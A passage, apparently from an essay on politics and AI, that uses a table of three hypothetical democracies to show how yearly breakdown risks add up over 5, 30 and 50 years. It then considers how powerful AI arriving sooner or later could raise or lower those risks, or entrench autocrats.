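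Over longer periods, a country's present condition matters less. The table compares three imaginary democracies. The first two are stable, with different yearly risks of breakdown. The third is already in decline and has a 5 percent risk each year for ten years, or about 40 percent over the decade. If it survives that decade, its risk falls to 0.5 percent a year.

| Democracy | Breakdown within 5 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
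|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, 0.5% a year | 2.5% | 14% | 22% |
| Stable, 2% a year | 10% | 45% | 64% |
| In decline, then 0.5% a year | 23% | 46% | 51% |

Over five years, the democracy in decline is more than twice as likely to break down as the stable one with the higher long-run risk. Over 30 years the two are about equally likely to break down, and over 50 years the stable one is more likely to. Whether a government is in decline now is therefore the main thing to look at for someone who expects powerful AI within five years, but the long-run risk matters at least as much to someone planning for 2055.

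Powerful AI could change a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown. Suppose a stable democracy has a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, and AI raises it to 2 percent. If AI arrives in two years, the chance of a breakdown within 30 years is 44 percent. If it arrives in 15 years, the chance is 31 percent. But if better oversight and legal limits led AI to reduce the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, and it arrived in two years, the 30-year chance would be about 4 percent. Historical data can't show which scenario is closer to the truth, because no country has yet had AI this powerful.

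AI could also lower a country's chance of being a democracy without causing any more breakdowns. The country in the earlier example, which could lose its democracy and regain it, had a 75 percent chance of being a democracy after 30 years. If AI let every autocrat who took power keep it, that chance would fall to 55 percent.
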